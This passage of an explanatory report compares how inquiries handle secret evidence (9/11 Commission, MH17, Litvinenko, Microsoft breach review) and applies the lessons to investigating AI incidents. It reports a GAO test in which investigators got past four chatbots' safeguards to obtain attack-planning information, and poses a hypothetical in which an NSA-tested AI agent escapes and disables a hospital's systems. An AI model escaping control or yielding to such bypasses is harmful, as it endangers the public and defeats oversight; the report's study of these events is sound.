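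Officials in both countries also worried about damaging a prosecution. American officials thought a judge might throw out intelligence evidence if prosecutors had been too involved in collecting it. Canadian officials thought that anything CSIS gave the police might have to go to the defence, so they considered it safer to give the police less. Major called this approach "misguided", because the duty to disclose depends on whether information may be relevant, not on which agency has seen it. The Canadian Bar Association's *Investigation of the Bombing of Air India Flight 182* argued that withholding intelligence from the police or prosecutors can weaken the prosecution's case as well as the defendant's rights.

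Retention rules caused trouble because the agencies needed different things from the same recording. An intelligence officer may need only a summary of a phone call, but a court needs the original and a record of who has handled it. AI transcripts present the same problem. METR and Redwood could check GPT-5.6 Sol's misreadings only because OpenAI had kept the originals.

Finally, nobody was responsible for putting all the evidence together. Several people in the CIA's Bin Ladin unit opened the March 2000 cable about Hazmi's flight, but the officer who had followed the case had moved on, and none of the others acted. The analyst who connected the cables in August 2001 had been asked to do it in her free time. In Canada, Major found that in the early 1990s the agencies agreed in advance on their answers to outside reviewers, to avoid contradictions and give the impression that they had cooperated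 better than they had. The RCMP also wrongly told Bob Rae, who led the 2005 review published as Public Safety Canada's *Lessons to be learned*, that it had given CSIS the Air India telex.

### What the barriers protect

The American wall between intelligence and criminal investigators had a serious purpose, and the judges on the surveillance court wanted to keep much of it even after the September 11 attacks. In October 2001 Congress changed FISA so that foreign intelligence needed to be only "a significant purpose" of a wiretap. The following May, *In re All Matters Submitted to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* (Lamberth, 2002) still barred prosecutors from recommending or directing FISA wiretaps, and all the judges then on the court backed the opinion. They had some reason to distrust the FBI, whose agents had given the court inaccurate statements about what they had shared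 with criminal investigators.

On appeal, the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers argued in *In Re Appeal from July 19, 2002 Decision* that the Constitution requires an ordinary warrant when the main purpose is a criminal investigation. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review disagreed and struck down the restrictions, saying that the wall had created "dangerous confusion" and "perverse organizational incentives". It admitted that the constitutional question had no definitive answer. It still barred the government from using FISA solely to gather evidence of past crimes in order to punish someone, or to investigate ordinary crimes unconnected with foreign intelligence.

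Later experience partly supports the defence lawyers. A surveillance court opinion released in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of foreign intelligence data, including searches for people arrested during protests in 2020. The searches were made under a different part of the surveillance law, but they show that investigators can misuse information that others collected under looser rules when they have easy access to it.

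Suppose the NSA, while looking for spies, intercepted messages between an AI developer's employees and a foreign customer. If it could give all the messages to a state attorney general, she might build a consumer protection case without serving a subpoena. The developer might not learn that the case came from intercepted messages, and then it couldn't challenge how the government got them.

Wide access also makes large leaks easier. After 2001 the State Department made many of its diplomatic cables available on a military network. Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 of them and gave them to WikiLeaks in 2010, and the department then cut the network's access to its cable database. In 2023 the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard computer support worker who had posted secret documents in an online chat group. But neither leak is a reason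 to withhold one NSA report from an agent who was looking for Mihdhar.

More sharing can also make important material harder to find. A 2015 Canadian law let government departments exchange security information more freely. *Share*, a chapter in a book on Canadian security law, argues that the law did nothing about turning intelligence into evidence, the problem the Air India inquiry had spent four years on, and risked creating a "data haystack". American officials had plenty of warnings in the summer of 2001, but the FBI's head of counterterrorism told the 9/11 Commission that he wished he had had 500 analysts studying threats from Bin Ladin instead of two.

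### Which barriers to remove

The American case supports giving investigators access to evidence based on what they are investigating, not on their job title. Jane excluded the *Cole* agent because he was a "criminal" agent, although he knew more about al-Qaeda than the person assigned the search. The case also supports putting permissions on each document, so that a notice forbidding disclosure doesn't outlast the agency's objection. Limits on the power to collect evidence are still worth keeping. A court should ask why the government wants an intelligence wiretap and stop prosecutors from using one to avoid an ordinary warrant.

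The Air India case supports stopping automatic erasure as soon as a serious event occurs, without waiting for another agency to ask. It also supports no longer withholding information from the police in the hope of keeping evidence from the defence. It does not support giving the police every informant's name or putting intelligence work back under the RCMP. According to The Georgia Straight's *John Major's Air India inquiry's key findings* (2010), the inquiry found no "silver bullet" and said that neither intelligence nor law enforcement should always take priority. Major wanted a more powerful national security adviser to coordinate the agencies.

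For AI incidents, the law already permits much of the sharing that these cases support. A regulator investigating a break-in by an AI agent would need the original transcripts and logs, and would need to know whether a foreign government was directing the agent. The regulator would rarely need to know which informant or intercept revealed the government's role.

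## How have inquiries used secret evidence and still published findings?

An investigator who obtains secret evidence has to tell the public what it shows without revealing the secret. Five bodies have done this with varying success: the 9/11 Commission, the Dutch Safety Board, the British inquiry into the death of Alexander Litvinenko, the US Cyber Safety Review Board, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. Only GAO was examining AI, but the others faced problems that an AI inquiry would share, such as classified intelligence, suspects abroad and a company that held most of the records.

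### The 9/11 Commission and the president's briefings

Congress created the 9/11 Commission in November 2002 with five Republican and five Democratic members. It could subpoena documents and testimony if its chairman and vice chairman agreed or if six members voted to do so. The commissioners and about 80 staff had security clearances, and they reviewed more than 2.5 million pages of documents.

The 9/11 Commission subpoenaed the Federal Aviation Administration, the Pentagon and New York City. The city had withheld transcripts of hundreds of interviews with firefighters, which "significantly impeded" the investigation, according to the 9/11 Commission (2003). The Commission never subpoenaed the White House, although the two were in dispute over the President's Daily Brief, a short intelligence report for the president and a few senior officials. The National Security Archive (2004), a research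 group that publishes declassified documents, quotes President Bush's press secretary calling the brief "the most highly sensitized classified document in the government".

The two sides reached a deal in November 2003. Jamie Gorelick, a Democratic commissioner, and Philip Zelikow, the executive director, could read all the relevant articles, which numbered in the hundreds. The chairman, Thomas Kean, and the vice chairman, Lee Hamilton, could read a smaller selection. The Los Angeles Times (2003) reported that some commissioners sharply criticised the limits on who could see the documents and what those readers could tell everyone else. Tim Roemer, a Democratic member, wanted a subpoena instead. Richard Ben-Veniste, another commissioner, told CBS News that the plan was "not a perfect arrangement" but gave the Commission the access it needed. In *Access to Presidential Daily Briefings*, the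 Family Steering Committee, a group of victims' relatives, demanded full access for all ten members and publication of the agreement.

The 9/11 Commission (2003) defended the deal on practical grounds. It thought the White House had a strong legal claim to the briefs and would have fought a subpoena to avoid setting a precedent. The Commission's report was due in May 2004, so a court case could easily have outlasted the investigation.

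Critics also feared that officials would cut passages before anyone read them (Center for Effective Government, *White House Grants Limited Access to 9/11 Information*, 2003). The Commission said that nobody was editing the relevant articles. However, the White House would not let the readers take their notes away, so most commissioners still didn't know what the briefs contained. The Commission again threatened a subpoena, which Kean told PBS was "always an option". In February 2004 the White House let all ten members read summaries that it had edited (Los Angeles Times, *9/11 Panel Is Granted More Access to Data*). Daniel Marcus, the Commission's general counsel, later called the outcome "a practical precedent" rather than a legal one (Government Executive, *9/11 commission sets precedent for executive privilege challenges*, 2004), which means a future White House could refuse the same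 request.

The private talks had not led to the public release of the brief of 6 August 2001, which had warned that Bin Ladin wanted to attack inside the United States. At a televised hearing on 8 April 2004, three commissioners pressed Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, to declassify it. Under this public pressure, the White House released the brief two days later.

The Commission published its 567-page report, including the August brief, in July 2004. The text had no blacked-out passages because staff had agreed the wording with government reviewers beforehand. The report criticised the CIA and the FBI in detail, including for failing to share evidence about Mihdhar and Hazmi.

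The 9/11 Commission's 7,000-word summary of the presidential briefs stayed secret. The National Archives' *High-Priority 9/11 Records* (2026) shows that a declassification board was still planning the summary's release in February 2026.

The Commission also didn't know that some evidence existed. The CIA would not let it question captured al-Qaeda members, so much of its account of the plot relied on written reports of their interrogations. In 2007 the public learned that the CIA had filmed some interrogations and destroyed the tapes in 2005. Kean and Hamilton accused the agency of obstructing their work, while the CIA said the Commission had never asked for tapes. A subpoena is of limited use when investigators don't know what evidence exists, and they could easily face the same problem with an AI developer's internal logs.

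### The 28 pages

An earlier congressional inquiry had more trouble publishing its findings. The House and Senate intelligence committees finished their joint investigation of the attacks in December 2002. The Bush administration removed a 28-page chapter on possible foreign support for the hijackers from the public version, which appeared in July 2003. The government released the chapter in July 2016 with some redactions.

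The chapter described contacts between the hijackers and people who might have had ties to the Saudi government. Many of these reports were unverified leads from FBI and CIA files. The 9/11 Commission followed up the leads and reported in 2004 that it had found no evidence that the Saudi government as an institution, or senior Saudi officials individually, had funded al-Qaeda. For 12 years the public could read that conclusion but not the chapter, and many people suspected that the missing pages contained something much worse.

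Like the Commission, the committees had clearances and subpoena power. But they argued about releasing their report only after finishing it, when the administration had little reason to compromise.

### Flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board, most of them Dutch. Ukraine handed the accident investigation to the Dutch Safety Board, an independent body that can demand information within the Netherlands but not from Russia or the Ukrainian army. The Board investigates causes but does not assign blame.

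One question was whether the Dutch intelligence services had known that the route was dangerous. The Board asked the responsible ministers to bring in the CTIVD, instead of searching the services' files itself. The CTIVD is the independent committee that oversees both the civilian service (AIVD) and the military one (MIVD). Its members and staff already had clearances and a legal right to see the services' records and question their employees, so they didn't have to negotiate for access as the 9/11 Commission had.

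The CTIVD (2015) investigated whether the services had a legal duty concerning the safety of foreign airspace, how they exchanged information with the aviation industry, and what they had known and passed on before the crash. It delivered its report to the Board on 10 April 2015. The Board published the full report on 13 October as an appendix to its own.

The CTIVD's 38-page *Toezichtsrapport naar aanleiding van de crash van vlucht MH17* (2015) concluded that the services had no such legal duty and had received no warning of a threat to airliners. The military service had heard that separatists had captured a base with Buk anti-aircraft missiles, but reliable sources said the missiles there did not work. The report gave this fairly specific account of what an intelligence agency knew without identifying the sources. The original intelligence stayed secret, so readers have to trust the committee's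 description of it.

The published review also helped others ask better questions. The committee prepared a summary for a parliamentary hearing, *Factsheet ten behoeve van de hoorzitting op 22 januari 2016* (CTIVD, 2016). MPs cited the review in written questions to ministers, asking why the Dutch counterterrorism coordinator had wanted an updated threat analysis in April 2014, three months before the crash. The Dutch lower house published the questions with the ministers' answers (Tweede Kamer, 2017).

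The Board's main report dealt with the physical evidence. According to DutchNews.nl (2015), the Board's chairman, Tjibbe Joustra, said a Buk launcher had fired the missile and that Ukraine should have closed the airspace, since information about the danger was available "well before the disaster". The Board narrowed the launch site to an area of about 320 square kilometres but did not say who had fired the missile. A Dutch court partly answered that question in 2022, when it convicted three men in their absence.

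The Dutch government later published a separate study, *Factual inquiry into the airspace closure above and around eastern Ukraine* (2021). According to Ukrinform's *MH17 case*, the study did not find enough facts to show that the Ukrainian officials responsible for the airspace had known of a threat to civil aircraft. Both conclusions can be right if the information existed but didn't reach the people who could have acted on it.

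### The Litvinenko inquiry

Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian security officer who had become a British citizen, died in London in November 2006 after drinking tea containing radioactive polonium-210. British prosecutors wanted to try two Russians, Andrey Lugovoy and Dmitri Kovtun, but Russia does not extradite its citizens. Without a trial, the remaining option was an inquest, a coroner's hearing into how someone died.

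Sir Robert Owen, a High Court judge, took over the inquest in 2012. His lawyers inspected secret government documents and told him that the documents established a prima facie case against the Russian state, meaning enough evidence to require an answer. But an inquest cannot legally hear evidence in secret. The government could protect the documents only by claiming public interest immunity, which excludes evidence from the proceedings. Owen would then have had to reach a conclusion about Russia while ignoring some of the most important evidence.

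Owen tried a compromise in May 2013, accepting most of the government's claim to secrecy but ordering it to disclose short summaries, known as gists, of some of the material. The Foreign Secretary challenged the order in court, and judges quashed it in November. Owen then dropped the question of Russian responsibility from the inquest. He had already asked ministers for a public inquiry, because the Inquiries Act 2005 allows an inquiry to hear secret evidence.

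Theresa May, then Home Secretary, had refused to set up the Litvinenko inquiry. One of her reasons, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *High Court quashes government’s refusal to proceed with Litvinenko inquiry* (2014), was that an inquiry would reveal no more to the public than the inquest would. Litvinenko's widow, Marina, challenged the refusal and won in February 2014, and May announced an inquiry that July. An inquiry could give the public a judge's conclusion that took the secret documents into account, even if May was right that the public would see no extra documents.

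The inquiry could compel witnesses in Britain but not in Russia, and neither suspect gave evidence. The Home Secretary decided which material had to stay secret and issued restriction notices covering it. Owen had no power to publish that material.

The closed hearings took place over several days in May 2015 in a government building in London. Only Owen, the witnesses, the inquiry's lawyers and the Home Secretary's legal team attended. The inquiry's lawyers questioned the witnesses, and the Home Secretary's team later sent Owen written arguments about which findings the secret evidence could support. Owen refused Marina Litvinenko's request for a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who looks after the interests of someone excluded from the room, so only the inquiry's lawyers could challenge the government's case at the hearings.

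The open hearings lasted 34 days, and 62 witnesses gave oral evidence, five of them by video link from abroad. The inquiry delayed the video feed to reporters by five minutes in case someone mentioned a secret by mistake.

The Litvinenko Inquiry's *Report into the death of Alexander Litvinenko* (2016) sets out the open evidence in four parts and the closed evidence in another, which is mostly unpublished. Its conclusions draw on both. The inquiry's chairman, Sir Robert Owen, wrote "I am sure" when a fact met the criminal standard of proof and "I find" when he considered it more likely than not. He was sure that Lugovoy and Kovtun had poisoned Litvinenko on purpose. He thought it a strong probability that the FSB, Russia's security service, had directed them, and he found that its head, Nikolai Patrushev, and President Putin had "probably approved" the operation.

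Readers can get some idea of how much the secret evidence mattered. Owen could not conclude from the open evidence that the polonium had probably come from Russia, because two experts accepted that a reactor elsewhere could have made it. The inquiry's specialist on Russian politics, Robert Service, lacked the evidence to say how closely Putin supervised the FSB. Owen understood him to think that Patrushev would probably have told Putin, but that nobody could yet prove it. Owen's finding on Putin was firmer. The secret evidence may explain the difference, although a judge who only had to decide what was probable might have reached the same view without it.

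The public version doesn't say whether Litvinenko worked for British intelligence. It also omits the inquiry's only recommendation, so nobody outside government can check whether officials followed it. The terms of reference excluded the question of whether Britain could have prevented the death, citing Owen's earlier view that nothing in the documents suggested officials should have seen a real and immediate threat to Litvinenko's life.

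Russia's foreign ministry called the inquiry "politically motivated" and complained that it lacked transparency, according to a live blog archived by News Sniffer. The complaint about transparency has some merit for the closed evidence. But the European Court of Human Rights, which did not see that evidence, also held Russia responsible in 2021. It relied partly on what the inquiry had published and partly on Russia's refusal to hand over its files.

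### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In 2023 hackers associated with China broke into email accounts that Microsoft ran for 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558, urges security reforms*. They had obtained a Microsoft signing key, which let them forge the digital passes an email system uses to identify users.

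The Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden had created by executive order in 2021, carried out the investigation. Its members came from industry and from government agencies such as the NSA and the FBI, where staff routinely hold clearances. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB)* describes it as an advisory body with a direct path to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the President. The board had no subpoena power, so it depended on companies to cooperate, which Microsoft did.

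The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) took about seven months and concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" (quoted in Schneier, 2024, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*). The Board blamed a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft and said the company's security culture needed an overhaul. It made 25 recommendations, including that Microsoft's leaders publish a plan for security reform and that cloud providers give customers, at no extra charge, the logs they need to detect an intrusion.

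The Board's questions also improved the public record before the report came out. In September 2023 Microsoft had published a theory of how the hackers probably got the key. It later told the Board that it had no evidence for an important part of the theory, but didn't correct its public statement until March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about it. The Board never learned how the hackers got the key. Microsoft didn't know either, and the gap was due to missing evidence rather than classification.

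Microsoft had good reasons to cooperate. The US government is one of its largest customers, and the victims included senior officials. A company with less to lose could have declined, and the Board could have done little except say so in its report.

The Board's other weakness was that an administration could end its work at will. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Board's. The Board was still investigating the Salt Typhoon telecoms hacks and had not reported. It is unclear whether the department has set up a successor.

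### GAO's test of four AI platforms

In GAO's case, its own investigators created the dangerous evidence. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, asked GAO to find out how people could misuse commercial AI tools. In spring 2026, investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. They randomly assigned two of the platforms to a scenario about a mass-casualty attack and the other two to one about an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm.

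According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, all four platforms at first triggered safeguards such as refusals, but investigators got past them and obtained feasible information in under 12 hours. They then checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. GAO dated the report 16 October and released it on 18 November.

GAO's legal right to demand records mainly covers federal agencies, but it didn't need that power for this study because its investigators used paid accounts, as any customer could. GAO has no role in the NSA's classified tests of AI models, but the study shows one way an auditor can get evidence without being invited.

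GAO's report names the four platforms but doesn't say which one produced which results, and it leaves out the prompts and the ways round the safeguards. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) says GAO was concerned that these details could help others repeat the experiments. That is a very good reason to withhold the prompts but a weaker one to withhold which platform produced which results, since all four supplied usable information. However, linking results to platforms could have encouraged readers to rank products that had faced different tests.

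GAO acknowledged other limits. According to MeriTalk, it agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured a single moment, were too few for statistical significance and did not support comparisons. Some of the platforms' answers contained mistakes, and for safety reasons investigators did not test every instruction. They also did not compare the answers with what someone could find through an ordinary web search. The study can therefore show that the safeguards failed in these cases, but not how often they fail or how much the AI helped.

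The report includes the companies' replies, which makes it easier to judge. In FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Kevin Walsh of GAO said that one company had reviewed more than 300 prompts and found that about a third of the answers were harmless, a third were refusals and the rest steered the user towards something safer. Walsh responded that investigators had still obtained what they wanted. OpenAI reran its requests on a newer model and reported more refusals, but nobody outside the company verified this for the report.

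Anthropic asked GAO to share any further detail it could to help the company reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. Developers have a stronger claim to that detail than the public does, because they can fix the problem.

GAO was testing from outside, so it also couldn't tell whether two companies had removed parts of the chat histories as a safety measure or because of an error. The companies' internal logs would probably show which.

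### How the arrangements compare

| Body | Independence | Power to compel evidence | Time taken | Missing from the public report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 Commission | Set up by Congress, with equal numbers from each party | Subpoenas, but negotiation with the White House | About 20 months | Most of the presidential briefs; the CIA's interrogation tapes |
| Dutch Safety Board and CTIVD | Both independent of the intelligence services | Strong in the Netherlands, none over Russia | 15 months from the crash | Who fired the missile; the original intelligence |
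| Litvinenko inquiry | A judge, but the Home Secretary controlled secrecy | Strong in Britain, none in Russia | 18 months, but more than nine years after the death | The secret evidence, any link to British intelligence and the recommendation |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Members from government and industry, whom the department could dismiss | None | About seven months | How the hackers got the key |
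| GAO | Works for Congress | Not used | About six months from testing to release | Prompts, bypass methods and which platform did what |

Legal powers seem to have mattered less than one might expect. The two fastest investigations didn't compel anyone to provide evidence, and the 9/11 Commission got the presidential briefs through threats and publicity. But the Cyber Safety Review Board was fortunate that the company cooperated, and GAO could use products that anyone could buy. An investigator who needs the internal records of a reluctant AI developer would have neither advantage.

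In the more convincing reports, someone outside the agency concerned read the original secret material, and the public knew who that was. The choice of reader still matters. Critics could reasonably ask whether Gorelick and Zelikow were the right people to read the briefs for everyone else, because Gorelick had been deputy attorney general under President Clinton and had helped write the rules separating intelligence from criminal investigations before 2001, and Zelikow had worked on President Bush's transition team. The CTIVD had no such connection to the decisions it reviewed.

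These reports also contained enough open evidence for readers to check much of the argument. Police traced polonium through hotels, offices and aircraft, and the Dutch Safety Board had pieces of the missile. Secret evidence supported or extended a case that people could already follow. A report on an AI incident could likewise use server logs and ordinary transcripts as its open evidence, and rely on an intercept only for a finding that they can't establish.

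Finally, the investigators stated their conclusions even when they had to withhold some of the reasons. Owen named Putin, and the CTIVD said what the Dutch services had heard about the missiles. The joint congressional inquiry, however, could not publish the evidence in its 28 pages or its conclusions about that evidence.

The Dutch arrangement would probably be the easiest to adapt to an AI incident. Civil investigators could run the main inquiry from the developer's and victim's records, and ask an oversight body with security clearance a narrow question, such as whether the NSA knew about the agent's activity and whom it told. In the United States, that body could be the NSA's inspector general, who already has access to the agency's files. However, the president can remove the inspector general, and the Secretary of Defense can block some of the inspector general's investigations on national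 security grounds.

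## Who can overrule a claim of secrecy?

Judges, legislators, inspectors general and declassification panels can all examine the basis for an agency's claim that evidence must stay secret, but few of them can order the agency to publish it.

An invented case helps show the differences. In spring 2027 the NSA is testing an AI agent on a secret network when the agent escapes and disables part of the computer system at a hospital in Albany, New York. The state's new AI office asks for the agent's logs, and the NSA replies that they are classified. The developer has no copy because the agent ran on the NSA's machines. The hospital has its own server records, but they can't show why the agent was there.

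The AI office couldn't get the logs by subpoena, because a state can't enforce its own subpoena against a federal agency. It would have to ask a federal court to review the agency's refusal, or find someone else with a right to see the logs.

### Courts and the state secrets privilege

In *Reynolds*, the case about the 1948 bomber crash, the Supreme Court allowed judges to accept a secrecy claim without reading the evidence. *Keeping Government Secrets* (Reagan, 2013), a guide for federal judges, describes what happens after a judge upholds a claim. Sometimes the case continues without the secret evidence, as if a witness had died. If the plaintiff needs that evidence to prove their case, or the defendant needs it for a defence, the judge may dismiss the case. Federal judges can usually read the secret evidence in their own cases if they choose to, because they don't need a security clearance.

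The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022) concerned a secret that was already widely known. The CIA had held Abu Zubaydah, a suspected al-Qaeda member, in secret prisons and tortured him. His lawyers wanted testimony from two former CIA contractors who had designed the interrogation programme, to help Polish prosecutors investigate. The CIA's director objected that their answers would confirm or deny that Poland had cooperated, although the European Court of Human Rights had already found that one of the prisons was in Poland.

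The Supreme Court upheld the claim anyway. It reasoned that official confirmation could damage the CIA's relations with foreign intelligence services even if the same facts had come out unofficially, and that testimony from the contractors would amount to official confirmation. It also thought Zubaydah had little need to prove the location, since his lawyers mainly wanted to know what had happened to him there.

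Justice Neil Gorsuch replied in his *Zubaydah* dissent that the contractors could use code names for the prisons, as they had in earlier testimony. He thought judges "often should" read the evidence behind a secrecy claim in private. He also cited former officials' estimates that 50% to 90% of classified material shouldn't be classified.

*The Chamber of Secrets* (Murphy, 2025) argues that the ruling effectively ended judicial review of some secrecy claims. The Congressional Research Service's *Abu Zubaydah and the State Secrets Doctrine* (2022) reads it more narrowly, as a decision about one set of questions to two witnesses. The ruling's wording supports the narrower reading, because judges must still decide for themselves whether a claim is valid. But they can base that decision on an agency head's written statement, so the review may be weak. *State Secrets Sidestep*, an article on the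 ruling, lists how far judges should defer to such statements among the unresolved questions.

The ruling would matter in Albany if the AI office tried to question the developer's engineers instead of the NSA. The government could argue that the engineers' answers would confirm a secret on the NSA's behalf, as the CIA contractors' answers would have done for the CIA.

Gorsuch counted 16 uses of the state secrets privilege from 1961 to 1980 and 49 from 2002 to 2021, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. Judges sometimes resist. In 2014 a federal judge refused to dismiss a challenge to the government's no-fly list, and said the privilege was "not a doctrine of sovereign immunity" (The Intercept's *Judge Says Government Can't Use State Secrets to Toss No-Fly List Challenge* (2014)). This was rare enough that the Federation of American Scientists' *Court Denies Motion to Dismiss State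 Secrets Case* first called it apparently unprecedented, then added a correction about an earlier example. Published rulings can't give a reliable success rate. The law review article *The Shadow of State Secrets* points out that they omit sealed opinions and lawsuits that people drop once the government threatens to use the privilege.

Courts have also not settled whether a judge may use the secret evidence to decide who should win. Three Muslim men in California accused the FBI of spying on them because of their religion, and an appeals court refused to dismiss their claims solely because some of the evidence was privileged. In April 2026 the Supreme Court set that decision aside without answering the question, after the government said a key informant had changed his story, according to Bloomberg Government's *US High Court Tosses Ninth Circuit Ruling in State-Secrets Case* (2026).

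Judges can be much more sceptical when the important evidence is public. In 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Defense Department had illegally retaliated against Anthropic by calling it a "supply chain risk". She relied on what President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth had said and done at the time, according to Law&Crime's *Judge finds 'empty invocation of national security' was no 'blank check'* (2026). However, the government was defending a punishment in that case rather than a claim of secrecy.

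### Freedom of information suits

The AI office could request the logs under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), as any member of the public could. The NSA would have 20 working days to decide, though agencies often take much longer, and the office could then sue. The Act bars US intelligence agencies from giving records to foreign governments, so a foreign regulator could not make the same request.

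In court, an agency normally has to provide an itemised list of what it is withholding and why. This is called a Vaughn index, after a 1973 case, and one example is the list of 30 records in Protect Democracy's lawsuit over the AI testing framework. The judge can read the records in private and order the agency to release any that it has classified improperly. But the agency can avoid providing a list if it persuades the judge that merely admitting the records exist would reveal a secret.

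The law requires judges to review the claim afresh, but according to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 1*, courts often defer heavily to agencies on classified records. Perlin (2020) tested this by grading the quality of the statements that agencies gave to courts. When those statements were substandard, the government still won 76.2% of the time, and their quality had no statistically significant effect on who won. This suggests that agencies have little reason to explain themselves carefully. It doesn't show that judges were wrong in three-quarters of those cases, because some of the withheld records may have contained real secrets that officials described badly.

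In the Albany case the NSA could also rely on the 1959 law that protects information about its activities, even if a judge decided that the logs were not properly classified.

### Criminal trials

The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 (CIPA) gives federal judges more leverage, but only in criminal cases. Congress passed it partly to deal with "graymail", in which defendants threaten to reveal secrets at trial unless the government drops the charges.

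A defendant who wants to use classified evidence must give notice, and the judge decides in a closed hearing whether it is relevant and admissible. When the two sides exchange evidence before trial, the judge can allow only defence lawyers with security clearances to see classified material, and can let the government supply redacted documents or summaries. The government can offer a substitute for use at trial, such as a summary or a statement admitting the facts that the evidence would prove. The judge should accept the substitute only if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to mount a defence. Jurors don't need clearances, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)*.

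If the judge rejects the substitute and the Attorney General still objects to disclosure, the judge has to keep the evidence secret. But the judge can then dismiss the charges or impose a lesser penalty on the government, as the Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Classified Information and the Rights of Criminal Defendants* (2012) explains, so the government may lose the prosecution if it keeps the evidence secret.

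That choice puts pressure on officials only if they want a conviction. In 1989 the Attorney General refused to release classified information that Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief, needed to defend himself against charges of lying about secret supplies to Nicaraguan rebels. The judge dismissed the charges. An independent prosecutor had brought the case, so the Attorney General could protect the CIA's secrets without giving up a prosecution of his own.

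If prosecutors charged one of the developer's engineers over the Albany break-in, her lawyers with security clearances might see the logs, but they couldn't pass the logs to the AI office. The Justice Department could also avoid this disclosure by not charging anyone.

### Closed hearings in Britain

British courts can hear secret evidence in some civil cases under the Justice and Security Act 2013. If GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had run the Albany test on a British hospital instead, the hospital could sue and the government could ask for a "closed material procedure". To allow one, the judge would have to find that the case involved evidence that would damage national security if disclosed, and that a closed procedure was in the interests of the fair and effective administration of justice.

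The judge and the government's lawyers then see secret evidence that the hospital and its own lawyers cannot see. A special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer, represents the hospital's interests in the closed part of the hearing. The advocate can talk freely to the hospital before reading the secret material. Afterwards, the advocate needs the court's permission to discuss the case with the hospital, and the government can object. If the logs contained signs that the hospital had left a password exposed, the advocate might be unable to ask the hospital whether that was true.

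The judge must consider giving the excluded party a summary, but the summary cannot include anything that would damage national security. If the government refuses to disclose something that the judge thinks it should, the judge can stop it from relying on the point or require it to make a concession. This resembles the choice that CIPA gives American prosecutors, except that it also applies when the government is the defendant.

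The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) lists 13 applications to use the procedure in the year to June 2025, all from ministers. Eleven concerned Afghans and their relatives seeking relocation to Britain or a decision about their right to stay. Courts approved the use of the procedure in 16 cases, some from earlier years, and revoked none of their approvals. The government made five applications in the procedure's first year, according to BBC News' *How many times did court doors close?*.

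These cases vary widely in how long they take. In one company's challenge to a national security order, a closed procedure was approved within four days. In a claim against the police in Northern Ireland, the police applied for a closed procedure in January 2016 and the plaintiffs lost in 2025. Abu Zubaydah's claim for damages against the British government was still going on more than five years after the government applied for closed hearings.

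Courts may also be able to hold closed hearings when someone challenges a public inquiry's rulings. Solicitors Journal's *Witness IIA126 v Chair of Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan* describes a High Court ruling that judges can use the 2013 Act alongside a power the courts already had. A court could therefore hear a challenge over secrecy in an AI inquiry partly in closed session.

### Legislatures

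US intelligence agencies must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, including significant failures. The Albany break-in would probably qualify. The committees could then question officials, demand the logs and have staff with security clearances study them. They also help set the NSA's budget, which gives the agency a strong reason to cooperate.

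In exceptional cases involving covert action, the president can limit notice to eight people: the party leaders in each chamber and the most senior member from each party on the two committees. Presidents have also briefed similarly small groups on other secret programmes. After one such briefing in 2003 on the NSA's warrantless surveillance, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to the vice president that he couldn't properly evaluate the surveillance because he couldn't consult his staff or lawyers. A senator given the Albany logs without technical help would also be unable to evaluate them properly.

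Members also can't freely publish what they learn. The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in Congress, but their own chamber can discipline them for revealing secrets. In May 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how the government was interpreting a surveillance law, but he couldn't disclose the interpretation. The public found out in 2013, when NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked the details. Members sometimes reveal more, as Senator Warner did in his public remarks about the Mythos tests, though he didn't release any supporting documents.

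A congressional committee can vote to publish secret material. If the president objects, the full chamber can decide. In practice, committees usually negotiate with the executive branch. The Senate Intelligence Committee spent more than five years investigating the CIA's interrogations before it published a summary of almost 500 pages in December 2014. The full report of more than 6,000 pages stayed secret. The Supreme Court drew on the summary in *United States v. Zubaydah*.

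British legislators have less control over publication. The prime minister checks reports by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee for sensitive material before they are published. The committee sent its report on Russia to Boris Johnson in October 2019, but the public did not see it until July 2020, after a general election.

### Inspectors general and whistleblowers

An inspector general audits and investigates an agency from inside. The NSA's inspector general could read the Albany logs without waiting for a court and interview the people who ran the test. The inspector general can recommend changes and report to Congress, but can't order the agency to declassify the findings. Inspectors general also lack job security. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required.

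Employees and contractors of an intelligence agency can take a classified complaint about a serious problem, known as an "urgent concern", to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If so, the agency's head has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If not, the employee can still approach the committees, but must first tell the agency's head and follow instructions on how to contact the committees securely.

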